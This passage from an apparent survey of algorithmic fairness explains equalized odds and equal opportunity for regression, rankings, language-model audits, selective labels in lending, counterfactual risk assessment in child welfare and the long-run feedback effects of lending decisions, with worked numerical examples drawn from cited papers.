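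Another response is to compare only average predictions, which misses differences in the spread of errors. An insurer might overestimate and underestimate costs equally often, by $500 in one group and by $5,000 in the other. The average error would be zero in both groups, but if premiums matched predicted costs, overcharged people would pay $5,000 too much in the second group and only $500 too much in the first.

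Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, avoid both problems by turning the question round. They train one model to guess a person's group from the actual outcome, and another to guess it from the outcome and the prediction together. If equalized odds holds, the prediction adds nothing, so the second model should do no better. By Bayes' rule, the guesses also show how much more common a prediction r is in one group than in the other:

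P(r | G=1, y) / P(r | G=0, y) = [P(G=1 | y, r) / P(G=0 | y, r)] × [P(G=0 | y) / P(G=1 | y)].

Suppose group 1 makes up half of the people with costs near $5,000, but 75% of those in this cost range for whom the insurer predicted $8,000. The density ratio is then (75/25) × (50/50) = 3, so group 1 members with these costs are three times as likely to get that inflated prediction as members of the other group with the same costs.

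Steinberg's team tried this on simulated data for 1,000 people. When the predictions were equally good for both groups, both models guessed the group no better than chance. When the groups' predictions differed in spread, adding the prediction raised the accuracy of the guesses from 59% to 76%. A single extreme case can dominate an average of density ratios, so the team also proposed a measure based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This measure runs from 0, for no violation, to 1, and was 0.32 when the spreads differed. Either measure can miss a violation if the models guess the group poorly.

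The same idea can guide training. *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* (2023) shuffles the group labels, as in a permutation test, which breaks any link between group and prediction. Shuffling also breaks the legitimate link between group and outcome, so each record gets the weight P(y | g) / P(y) to restore it. If 73% of group 1 and 62% of everyone have the positive outcome, a record with that outcome that is labeled group 1 after the shuffle gets a weight of 0.73 / 0.62, or about 1.18. The weighted records show what the data would look like under equalized odds, which gives training a target. Xi and Yu instead adapt the reweighting method that Amsterdam used, replacing shares of people with estimated densities. Their method also works when the protected attribute is a number, such as age.

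No method can guarantee a useful numeric predictor that satisfies equalized odds exactly. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) shows that a predictor with no random element satisfies equalized odds only if, for each outcome, the features other than group membership produce every prediction with the same density in all groups. A lender who refuses to randomize can't use the repair for binary classifiers, which adds noise to the predictions for the better-predicted group.

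A yes-or-no prediction can decide who receives an amount that varies from person to person, such as a loan. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, simulated two groups of loan applicants who were equally likely to qualify, although one group asked for $50,000 more on average. Enforcing equalized odds left a gap of $25,384 in average lending and lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 79.5%. Equalizing average lending directly closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But it can do so only by approving a smaller share of the group that asks for more, and whether that is fairer depends on why they need larger loans.

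### Rankings and limited places

A ranking doesn't classify anyone as positive or negative. It only puts people in order, so pairwise fairness compares people two at a time. Suppose Y = 1 means that a candidate is qualified. A qualified candidate from any group should then have the same chance of ranking above an unqualified one:

P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0, Gᵢ = g) is the same for every group g.

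*Comparative Separation* (2026) points out that the same approach works for numeric outcomes. An auditor can take pairs of people and check how often the person with the higher outcome also has the higher prediction. This avoids estimating densities, but it ignores how large the mistakes are.

Pairwise fairness also ignores where in the ranking the mistakes occur. Suppose a search returns eight candidates in this order: a qualified member of group A, two unqualified people, two qualified members of group B, two more unqualified people, and another qualified member of A. The first candidate from A ranks above all four unqualified people and the last above none, so A's qualified candidates rank higher in four of their eight comparisons with unqualified people. Each qualified candidate from B ranks above two unqualified people, so B's total is also four of eight, and the ranking is fair by the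 pairwise standard. But an employer who interviews only the top candidate meets no one from B, and one who interviews the top five meets both qualified candidates from B and only one from A.

Limited places cause a further difficulty. With a fixed threshold, the decision about an applicant depends only on that person's own score and group. With a fixed number of places, it also depends on who else applies. Suppose a firm has ten interview slots and twelve qualified applicants, six from each group, who alternate in the ranking. It interviews five from each, so the TPR is 83% in both groups. The next year the same twelve apply again, along with six more qualified people from group A who have more experience and rank above them all:

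| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First year, qualified applicants interviewed | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Second year, qualified applicants interviewed | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

There is now a 33-point gap, although the firm scored everyone by the same rule and interviewed no unqualified people. Three members of group B went from true positives in the first year to false negatives now, though nothing about them has changed.

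Knowing exactly who is qualified no longer guarantees equal opportunity either, because the firm has to turn some qualified people away. It could choose among the qualified people by lottery, as in Long's caving trip example, but then it would have to ignore differences in experience. Limited places also complicate audits, because the usual standard error assumes that decisions are independent, and here giving one person a place takes it from someone else.

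### Language models

If a language model must choose from a fixed list of answers and the correct one is known, an auditor can calculate its error rates like those of any other classifier. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), for example, trains language models further on the *Bias in Bios* data and compares their recall for biographies that use "she" and "he". If a model's answers to the same question vary, the auditor can ask it several times and count how often each answer occurs.

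Refusals need to be counted as a separate kind of prediction. A model that screens applicants might answer "qualified" or "unqualified", or decline to answer. Even with two actual outcomes and two groups, full equalized odds then requires four equations instead of two. Leaving the refusals out could hide that the model declines to answer more often for qualified people in one group than in the other.

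The same study also measures how much more probability a model assigns to "he" than to "she" in a sentence about a given occupation. This can reveal a stereotype, but it isn't an error rate, because neither pronoun is wrong. A model that associates surgeons with men might still identify male and female surgeons equally well from their biographies.

Open-ended text has the same problem on a larger scale. If a manager asks a model to write a reference for an employee, many different letters would be acceptable, so there is no single outcome Y to condition on. Treating a letter written by a person as the correct answer doesn't help much, because every letter is unique, like an exact medical cost, and there is no obvious way to sort letters into ranges as there is for costs.

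An auditor can still ask narrower questions that have answers, such as whether the letter mentions a degree listed in the employee's file, and compare the share of listed degrees left out for each group. But a model could mention everyone's degrees and still write less warmly about women. Comparing the average warmth of letters for men and women would detect that, but a comparison that ignores how well each person did the job is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds.

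## When the outcome is seen only after a favourable decision

A loan has a much clearer outcome than a reference letter, because the borrower either repays or defaults. But a lender sees that outcome only for the applicants it approves. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when a decision determines which outcomes are recorded. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only after granting it, and a university sees grades only for the students it admits. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among everyone who would repay, but the lender can't identify the rejected applicants who would have repaid.

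*Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) traces the problem to David Helmbold and others, who studied it in 2000 as "apple tasting", since you have to bite an apple to find out whether it is good. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) distinguishes this from the better-known bandit problem, in which a gambler sees the payoff of whichever slot machine he plays. A lender who approves an applicant learns the result, and therefore whether a rejection would have been a mistake, but a lender who rejects an applicant does not find out whether that decision was right.

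### Measuring the rate on accepted applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender approves 400:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Rejected | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The TPR is 300 out of 500, or 60%. But the lender knows only the total in the second row, not how it splits. An auditor who keeps only the people with recorded outcomes finds 300 who repaid, all approved, and so gets a TPR of 100%. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that this happens in every group under every policy, so the measured gap is always zero. The FPR is also 100%, since the lender approved all 100 recorded defaulters. Any lender would therefore pass a test of equalized odds that used only recorded outcomes.

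The lender can calculate positive predictive value, here 75%, from the first row alone and compare it between groups without knowing anything about the people it rejected. It can therefore measure predictive parity despite selective labels, but not equal opportunity. Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that its TPR is between 33%, if all 600 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 100%, if none would have.

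### Filling in the missing labels

A lender can narrow that range by training a second model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this imputation. The audit then uses real labels for approved applicants and predicted ones for the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the effect of the second model's mistakes on the TPR of a group:

observed TPR = true TPR × (1 − rε/φ).

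Here r is the share of the group that the lender rejects, and φ is the group's base rate after imputation. The mean imputation error, ε, is the share of rejected people predicted to repay minus the share who really would. Suppose the model predicts that 100 of the rejected people would repay, when 200 really would. Then r = 0.6, ε = (100 − 200)/600 = −1/6 and φ = (300 + 100)/1,000 = 0.4. The factor in brackets is 1.25, so the observed TPR is 75% instead of 60%.

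The TPR here depends only on how many rejected applicants the model predicts would have repaid, so it would still be correct if the model picked the wrong 200. In the extreme case, assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted brings the observed TPR back to 100%. The observed TPR can also be too low. If loan officers rejected people for good reasons that are missing from the files, a model trained on approved applicants will predict that too many of the rejected would have repaid.

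Comparing groups cancels these errors only if the errors are similar in size. Suppose a second group has a true TPR of 75% and the model counts its rejected applicants correctly. Both groups then have a measured TPR of 75%, which hides the real gap of 15 percentage points.

Valdrighi and colleagues give conditions under which the true gap cannot exceed a chosen tolerance ω. Write b for a group's bias, rε/φ, and v for the larger of the two groups' biases. It is enough that

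- the observed gap is at most (1 − v)ω/2, and
- the two groups' biases differ by at most (1 − v)ω/2.

With a tolerance of 5 points and v = 0, each limit is 2.5 points. In the example, the observed gap is zero, but the biases are −0.25 and 0. They differ by 25 points, ten times the limit, so the lender can't claim to be within the tolerance.

The second condition can't be checked directly, because ε depends on labels that nobody has. The researchers estimate ε from people whom the lender accepted at some point, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected. If a profile makes up 10% of the rejected but 2% of the accepted, each accepted person with that profile counts five times. They then add a margin for uncertainty, which grows as the two populations become less alike and shrinks with more data.

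This last step seems to have a gap. The margin gives only an upper limit on ε, but the proof uses it as a limit on the absolute value of ε. The example has a negative ε, which an upper limit would not rule out. A matching lower limit should fix this.

### An algorithm that does without the missing labels

Their algorithm, SELLF, trains a policy for accepting people together with a model for imputing labels. The policy maximizes profit but incurs one penalty when the observed gap exceeds half the tolerance and another when the people it rejects differ too much from those it has accepted before. The second penalty leads the policy to accept some people it would otherwise reject, so that the imputation model doesn't have to impute labels for people unlike any in its training data.

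The researchers tested SELLF in a simulation based on the credit scores of Black and white borrowers, in which each loan also raised or lowered the borrower's later score. A repaid loan earned 0.2 units and a default lost 0.8. The tolerance was 5 points:

| Method | True TPR gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit only | 38 points | 625 |
| Three methods that limit the gap among accepted people | 30 to 41 points | 627 to 630 |
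| A fairness method that sees all labels | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 246 |

The three methods in the second row had nothing to correct, since the gap among accepted people is always zero. They ended up about as unfair as the method that ignored fairness. SELLF nearly closed the gap but reduced profit by about 60%.

It also earned more than the method with all the labels, because it accepted riskier applicants. The method with all the labels is a different algorithm, not an upper limit on what is achievable, so the result doesn't mean that missing labels do no harm. The researchers also simulated bail and school admission, using other fairness criteria. In the school simulation, no method got within the tolerance, not even the one with all the labels.

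### Accepting some doubtful cases to learn

Reweighting accepted people works only if the lender has accepted at least a few of every kind of person it rejects, which a fixed cut-off rules out. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank that makes money if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank starts with a cautious cut-off on the FICO credit score, records who repays, fits a model to these records and then lends according to the model. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, and more data didn't help. Lower first cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

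A bank can get stuck this way because many learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes. Suppose a bank lends only to people with scores above 700, and they all repay. The model has no recorded mistakes, so nothing prompts the bank to try people with scores of 680, who might repay just as reliably. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a bank that starts too strict and never accepts anyone its previous rule would have rejected cannot reach the best rule.

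The remedy is exploration, which means accepting some doubtful cases to learn from them. The lender in the first table could approve a random 60 of the 600 people it would normally reject. If 20 of them repay, then about 200 of the 600 would have repaid, since the sample is one in ten. That puts the TPR of the lender's usual rule at 300 out of 500, the correct 60%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 60 trial loans, and its 95% interval runs from about 52% to 70%.

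The trial loans also lose $40,000 in total, while the 400 ordinary loans earn $150,000. This assumes, as before, that the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $1,500 on each default.

Exploration requires that no kind of applicant is shut out completely. It doesn't strictly require chance, since a lender could approve every tenth doubtful applicant. Kilbertus and colleagues reject the simplest version, deciding everything by coin flip, because a court would then release defendants at random. They propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which accepts everyone whose predicted prospects are good enough and gives the others a chance of acceptance that falls as their predicted prospects get worse.

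The researchers tried this on ProPublica's COMPAS data, treating each case as a parole decision. The fixed rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. By round 100 of 200, they were also ahead on total benefit, even counting their losses while learning. They also produced smaller differences in release rates between Black and white defendants. But comparing release rates tests demographic parity, so this result doesn't show whether exploration also narrows gaps in error rates. The researchers also had to treat the COMPAS records as complete, although the records probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

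Some judges and loan officers are more lenient than others, and Valdrighi and colleagues describe a proposal by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others to use this difference. Lenient officers accept people whom strict ones would reject, so their existing records show how such people turn out. This avoids deliberate experiments, but it only works if lenient and strict officers see similar applicants. It also leaves out anyone whom even the most lenient officer would turn down.

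### Keeping error rates equal while learning

A lender that explores may treat groups unequally until it has learned enough. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, studied how much performance is lost when this is forbidden. They require the groups' false positive rates to be nearly equal in every round. A positive decision is one that reveals the outcome, such as granting a loan. The same results hold for false negative rates, and equalizing those corresponds to equal opportunity in lending.

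Meeting the requirement before any data exist sounds impossible, but there is a simple way to do it. A lender that accepts everyone has an FPR and a TPR of 100% in all groups. These are the same figures that the flawed audit produced, but here they are true, because there are no rejected applicants to leave out. The method therefore has two phases:

1. Accept everyone for a while and record the outcomes.
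2. Use these records to rule out policies that look unfair, then keep learning while choosing only among the policies that remain.

For T applicants, the first phase lasts about √T rounds. The method makes about √T more mistakes than the best fair policy, and the gap in FPRs may exceed the target by about T^(−1/4). Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, a lender with a million applicants would accept the first 1,000, make about 1,000 extra mistakes and exceed the target by at most about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants, the gap could exceed the target by about 10 points. The lender with a million applicants could reduce the excess to 1 point by exploring for longer, but would then make about 10,000 extra mistakes.

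Bechavod and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this trade-off by more than such factors. Their proof uses two nearly identical populations and two accurate classifiers. One classifier is fair in the first population and the other in the second. To detect a gap of size γ, the lender needs about 1/γ² observations, because the standard error of a rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Until then it can't safely rely on either classifier, so much of the time it has to accept everyone or reject everyone, and in this example either policy is wrong half the time.

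In the mathematical analysis, keeping error rates equal during learning seems to add few mistakes, but every mistake counts the same. A bank might tolerate making 1,000 indiscriminate loans, but a court could hardly release the first 1,000 defendants whatever their record. The result also assumes that all applicants come from one unchanging population. Bechavod and colleagues did not test the method on data.

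### What random acceptance costs

Even limited exploration raises legal and ethical problems. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, warn that two people with the same file may get different answers, which could breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances. They see the greatest risk where decisions have serious consequences, where people expect equal treatment as individuals, and where there are too few decisions for the learning to bring benefits in time. Later improvements to the policy do little for people who have already lost out. Customers may also object to the use of chance, and research suggests that people accept random procedures more readily when these are familiar. Kilbertus and colleagues also concede that "not all exploring policies may be (equally) acceptable to society".

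The semi-logistic policy avoids part of this objection, since it uses chance only to offer opportunities that a fixed rule would have denied. But it still gives loans to people who will probably default and be worse off as a result. In criminal justice, the risk falls on third parties, who had no say in the experiment.

Lee and colleagues suggest concentrating exploration where predictions are most uncertain. A history of exclusion can leave a lender with little data on a group, and they argue that applicants shouldn't be penalized for that lack of data. One rule they discuss adds the margin of error to the predicted chance of repayment. With a threshold of 70%, an applicant at 62% with a margin of 10 points would get a loan, while one at 66% with a margin of 3 points would not. They distinguish this from affirmative action because it responds to uncertainty, not group membership. The rejected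 applicant might see little difference between the two, and so might a court if the margins closely track race.

Their own simulations offer little support for exploration. They compared five methods over ten quarters of simulated lending, using artificial data so that they knew how rejected applicants would have behaved. Three of the methods explored, choosing doubtful applicants at random, by predicted repayment or by uncertainty. All three performed much like the method that didn't explore.

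The fifth method did much better on fairness when the data contained moderate bias, without reducing profit. It trained the model on both actual results and an estimate of what rejected applicants would have earned or lost the bank, and used no trial loans. It is unclear why this helped. The paper defines rejecting a good borrower as a loss, but its training formula counts the predicted repayments of rejected applicants as a gain. Predicting repayment more often could therefore improve the model's training result.

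### When the decision changes the outcome

In lending, the missing label is at least a fixed fact about the applicant. The problem is harder when the decision is meant to prevent the outcome. Suppose a hospital predicts which patients will have a heart attack and treats those at highest risk. If the treatment works, many patients who would have had a heart attack don't, and an audit would count the original warnings about them as false positives. A new model trained on the hospital's records would learn to rate such patients as low risk, and doctors relying on it might stop treating them.

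In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in child welfare. American agencies receive over 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which to investigate. Some agencies use or are developing models that predict, for example, whether there will be another call about the same child. An investigation can change that outcome, so a model trained on past outcomes will underestimate the risk for the kinds of families that investigations have helped.

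Their solution is to define the error rates by what would happen under one fixed decision, usually doing nothing. Write Y⁰ for a person's outcome without the intervention and Y¹ for the outcome with it. Counterfactual equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of G given Y⁰. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that

P(Ŷ=1 | Y⁰=y, G=g) is the same in every group g, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The model must flag the same share in each group among children who would come to harm without an investigation, and likewise among those who would not. The same criterion can be applied to lending if the fixed decision is to approve the loan. "Counterfactual" here refers to a different decision about the same person. Other criteria concern what would have happened if the person had been of another race. Coston and colleagues consider these unsuitable for child welfare, where a worker has to respond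 to the danger the child is actually in.

### How ordinary equalized odds can mislead

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, illustrate the difference with a school district that gives tutors to students at risk of failing. The minority group has greater need and, so far, better access to tutors. Suppose there are 1,000 students in each group, and a tutor rescues 80% of those who would otherwise fail. The district then introduces a model that satisfies ordinary equalized odds. In both groups it flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass. With the need and access rates from the paper, the figures are:

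| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, had a tutor before the model | 240 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Passed thanks to the tutor | 192 | 64 |
| Failed | 208 | 136 |
| Flagged by the model, of those who would fail without a tutor | 186 (46%) | 115 (58%) |

If the district gives tutors to exactly the students the model flags, the share of minority students in need who get one drops from 60% to 46%, while the majority's share rises from 40% to 58%. The model treats the 192 rescued minority students as safe and flags only a tenth of them. More of the minority's need is hidden in the records because minority students had more tutoring. The gap grows as tutoring becomes more effective, and once tutors rescue more than about half of the students who need them, minority students are worse off than before the model.

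Coston and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy both an ordinary fairness criterion and its counterfactual version only under strong conditions, which are unlikely to hold in general. They also find that enforcing an ordinary criterion can widen the gap between groups on the counterfactual version.

### What the estimates assume

Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a child whose family the agency investigated. Coston, Mishler and their colleagues estimate the missing outcomes under three assumptions:

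- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the person received, and decisions about one person don't affect another's outcome.
- Positivity: everyone had some chance of receiving no intervention.
- Ignorability: among people with the same recorded information, the decision was unrelated to what would have happened without it.

Given these, an auditor can estimate each person's risk without intervention, μ₀, from similar people who received none. The counterfactual TPR of a group is the sum of μ₀ over the people the model flags, divided by the sum over everyone in the group. If a group has 100 flagged children with a risk of 60% each and 300 unflagged children with a risk of 10% each, 60 and 30 of them would be expected to come to harm without intervention, so the TPR is 60/90, or 67%.

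Checking the model only on the cases that nobody investigated would not be enough, because the model may predict better for families with a history of abuse than for others. The agency knows more about these families and is more likely to investigate them. The estimate depends less on μ₀ if workers' past decisions are modelled too. It is then accurate in large samples if either the model of μ₀ or the model of past decisions is right.

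Mishler and colleagues use such estimates to adapt the repair by Hardt and colleagues, which randomly changes some decisions in each group. The linear program is the same except that Y⁰ replaces Y. The repaired model may be more accurate than the original, which was trained to predict the wrong outcome.

Ignorability is the least secure of the assumptions, and no data can confirm it. Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable in child welfare because the records contain most of what call workers use. But a worker who hears panic in a caller's voice may investigate without recording why. The uninvestigated cases would then be safer than investigated cases with the same records, and the auditor would underestimate the risk in the investigated ones. If workers respond to such cues more often in one group, the estimated gap between groups will be wrong too.

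Positivity fails wherever the rules always require an intervention, as they might for a child with visible injuries. An auditor can leave such cases out, but the result then does not apply to them.

The choice of Y⁰ also reflects a view about who should get help. It suits child welfare, where an agency must respond to any child in danger, however likely the response is to succeed. A school with a limited number of tutors might care more about who would benefit. Some students who would fail without a tutor would also fail with one, and counterfactual equalized odds counts them as needing a tutor, along with the students a tutor would help. To tell the two groups apart, the school would have to know how each student would do both with and without a tutor, but it can observe only one of these outcomes.

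## When decisions change the people being judged

Decisions can also change people before they are next judged. A borrower who repays a loan gets a higher credit score and one who defaults gets a lower score, so the loans a bank approves this year affect which applicants look creditworthy next year. Researchers call this feedback. Equal opportunity doesn't measure how loans affect people afterwards, so a bank can satisfy it and still leave the group it was meant to protect worse off.

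### How lending moves a group's average score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. One of them, Moritz Hardt, had helped to introduce equal opportunity two years earlier. In their model, each applicant has a score x and a probability ρ(x) of repaying. A loan changes the borrower's score on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x)),

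where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the change after a default. If repaying adds 75 points and defaulting takes away 150, a loan raises the expected score only of people who have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. The scores of rejected applicants stay the same on average. The change in the whole group's average is

Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves.

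The bank has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always higher than the borrower's, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. A bank that maximizes profit then never lowers a group's average score, because everyone it approves can expect their score to rise.

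Suppose group A has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. With the figures above, a loan raises scores by an average of 52.5 points for those with a 90% chance and 7.5 points for those with a 70% chance, but lowers them by an average of 60 points for those with a 40% chance. Group B has 1,000 applicants, 800 with a 90% chance and 200 with a 40% chance. The bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default.

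Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance. Its TPR is 90% in group B (720 of 800 people who would repay) but 32% in group A (18 of 56). To equalize these rates, it could turn away good borrowers in B or accept worse risks in A. Because B is so much larger, accepting worse risks in A is cheaper. The bank therefore raises A's TPR to 90%, which means lending to everyone with a 90% or 70% chance and to 46 of the 60 people with a 40% chance. About 36 of the 86 borrowers default, and the group's average score falls by 15.6 points:

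| Share of group A approved | Policy | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Maximum profit | +10.5 |
| 40% | Best for A's scores | +12.0 |
| 60% | Lending with no net effect | 0 |
| 80% | Demographic parity | −12.0 |
| 86% | Equal opportunity | −15.6 |

Liu and colleagues use the name "outcome curve" for the graph of the last column against the first. If the bank approves people in order of their scores, the curve rises while the next person in line can expect to gain from a loan, peaks when that person would break even, and then falls. They describe a group as improving where the curve is above zero, stagnating where it is at zero, and suffering "active harm" where it is below. They also compare each policy with profit maximization. Approving between 20% and 42.5% of group A raises its scores more than maximizing profit does. Approving between 42.5% and 60% still raises them,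 but by less than maximizing profit does.

### Where the fairness criteria fall on the curve

Either criterion can lead to almost any point on the curve, depending partly on the sizes of the groups. If group B had 500 members instead of 1,000, with the same mix of risks, the bank would find it cheaper to turn away good borrowers in B. It would equalize the TPRs at 57% by approving 40% of group A, the best rate for A's scores. It would also refuse 146 of the 400 people in B with a 90% chance of repaying.

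Equal opportunity does more damage than demographic parity in the table, but Liu and colleagues give conditions under which the reverse can happen. They assume that the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted downwards, that the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone above A's average would raise that average. Under these assumptions, there is a range of group sizes for which demographic parity lowers A's average score and equal opportunity raises it.

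Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In A, 500 have a 90% chance of repaying and 500 have a 10% chance. In B, 600 have a 90% chance and 400 have a 65% chance. The same bank would lend to 500 people in A and 600 in B, but its TPR would be 90% in A and only 67.5% in B. The TPR is lower in B because more of the people who would repay look risky. The bank loses the least money in equalizing the rates if it cuts lending in A from 500 people to 375. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that the bank already approves less often.

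If a bank underestimates the scores of group A, it lends too little to that group whichever rule it follows. A fairness criterion that pushes the bank to lend more is then less likely to make it lend too much, so evidence of underestimation strengthens the case for either criterion.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank with a good model of how loans affect borrowers could instead maximize the group's average score while limiting how much profit it loses. In the table, lending to 40% of group A instead of 20% would cost the bank $10,000 and raise the average gain from 10.5 to 12 points. Equal opportunity would cost it $102,000 and lower the group's scores. However, the proposal measures welfare by scores, which leaves out the benefit that people who repay their loans get from using the money.

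### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues used the 2003 TransUnion data, on which Hardt and colleagues had tested their thresholds, to see where real scores would fall on the curve. They compared Black and white people, who made up 18% and 82% of the simulated population, and again set the changes in score at +75 and −150.

When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lent more cautiously under every rule and none lowered the average. Equal opportunity did no harm in either case, although in theory it can.

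These results depend on the two score changes the researchers chose. If a default lowered a score by 300 points instead of 150, a borrower would need an 80% chance of repaying to break even, and harm would begin at a lower rate of lending. The results also depend on assuming that rejection has no effect on average. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can slightly lower a real credit score, and that their model could include such effects.

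### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues studied a single round, partly because other economic changes might outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods. Alexander D'Amour and others at Google ran a similar lending model for 100 steps, leaving out such changes. Srinivasan (2020) reports in *ML-fairness-gym* that they compared a bank that maximized profit with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity at every step.

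The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the group that started with worse credit. It gave that group many more loans but caused more defaults. The gap in credit between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. Srinivasan points out that whether the group was better off depends on whether one measures loans or credit scores. Loans that people repay are a benefit in themselves, but a falling score makes the next loan harder to get, so the number of loans becomes a less reliable measure of welfare the longer the simulation runs.

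The team also found that equal TPRs at every step do not add up to equal TPRs overall. Suppose a bank has the same TPR in both groups each year, but the number of applicants who would repay changes:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, approved among those who would repay | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Year 2, approved among those who would repay | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
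| Both years | 370 of 500 (74%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the total. Most of group 2's good applicants applied in the year when the bank was strict with everyone, so an auditor who pooled the two years would find an 18-point gap even though the bank met the criterion in both. A bank could also treat the groups unequally every year and look fair in the pooled figures. When the population is changing, auditors should report each period separately as well as the total.

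### Where the qualification rates settle

A different question is whether the groups eventually become equally qualified. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied this with a model in which each person is either qualified or unqualified in each round. The decision maker sees only a feature that is related to qualification, such as a credit score. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and whether they were accepted. If α is the group's current qualification rate, the next one is

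α′ = g₀ × (1 − α) + g₁ × α,

where g₀ is the share of unqualified people who become qualified and g₁ is the share of qualified people who stay so. The rate stops changing when the numbers gaining and losing qualification are equal, which happens at α = g₀ / (g₀ + 1 − g₁).

Acceptance can affect g₀ and g₁ in two ways. It may give people a "leg-up", for example if a loan pays for training that makes the borrower better able to repay the next one. It may also cause a "lack of motivation", if people who are accepted feel less need to become or stay qualified. The table shows the long-run effect of a strict policy, which accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified ones, and a lenient policy, which accepts 90% and 40%:

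| | Acceptance helps | Acceptance discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted, qualified next time | 90% | 70% |
| Qualified and rejected, qualified next time | 70% | 90% |
| Unqualified and accepted, qualified next time | 30% | 10% |
| Unqualified and rejected, qualified next time | 10% | 30% |
| Long-run qualification rate, strict policy | 50% | 50% |
| Long-run qualification rate, lenient policy | 60% | 44% |

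This explains one of the paper's main results. Suppose qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, but one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. A profit-maximizing lender sets a higher threshold for that group, because an applicant from it with a given score is less likely to repay. Equal opportunity forces the lender to use the same threshold for both groups, so it accepts more people from the disadvantaged group and fewer from the other. The gap in qualification then narrows or stays the same if acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, and widens or stays the same if acceptance discourages them. Demographic parity works in the same direction.

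The result changes if the groups respond to decisions in the same way but the scores are biased. Zhang and colleagues consider a case in which acceptance helps and unqualified members of one group tend to score lower than unqualified members of the other. If the lender gains enough from a good applicant relative to what it loses on a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification between the groups. Demographic parity may also narrow it, but may overcorrect and make the other group the less qualified one.

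A fairness constraint can make groups unequal when they would have become equally qualified without it. Zhang and colleagues prove that both criteria do this if the groups' score distributions differ among people with the same qualification. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, had already found that demographic parity can have this effect. They also warn that demographic parity can make groups equal at a lower level of qualification.

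Changing thresholds cannot always equalize two groups' long-run qualification rates. With the first set of figures in the table, a group's rate would be 25% if the lender rejected everyone and 75% if it accepted everyone. If another group's rate could only vary between 80% and 95%, no pair of thresholds would make the two equal. Closing the gap would require support that helps people become or stay qualified, which in this model always raises the long-run rate.

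Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the TransUnion scores, and their ranking of the two criteria was nearly the opposite of Liu's. When acceptance helped and both groups responded alike, demographic parity usually led to equal repayment rates. Equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap when creditworthy people whom the lender rejected were likely to lose their ability to repay. The difference comes mainly from what the researchers assumed about bad loans. In Liu's model, a default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points, so generous lending can hurt. In Zhang's simulation, every acceptance improves the borrower's prospects, even if that borrower can't repay. Liu also judges success by whether the disadvantaged group's own average rises, while Zhang judges it by the gap between the groups.

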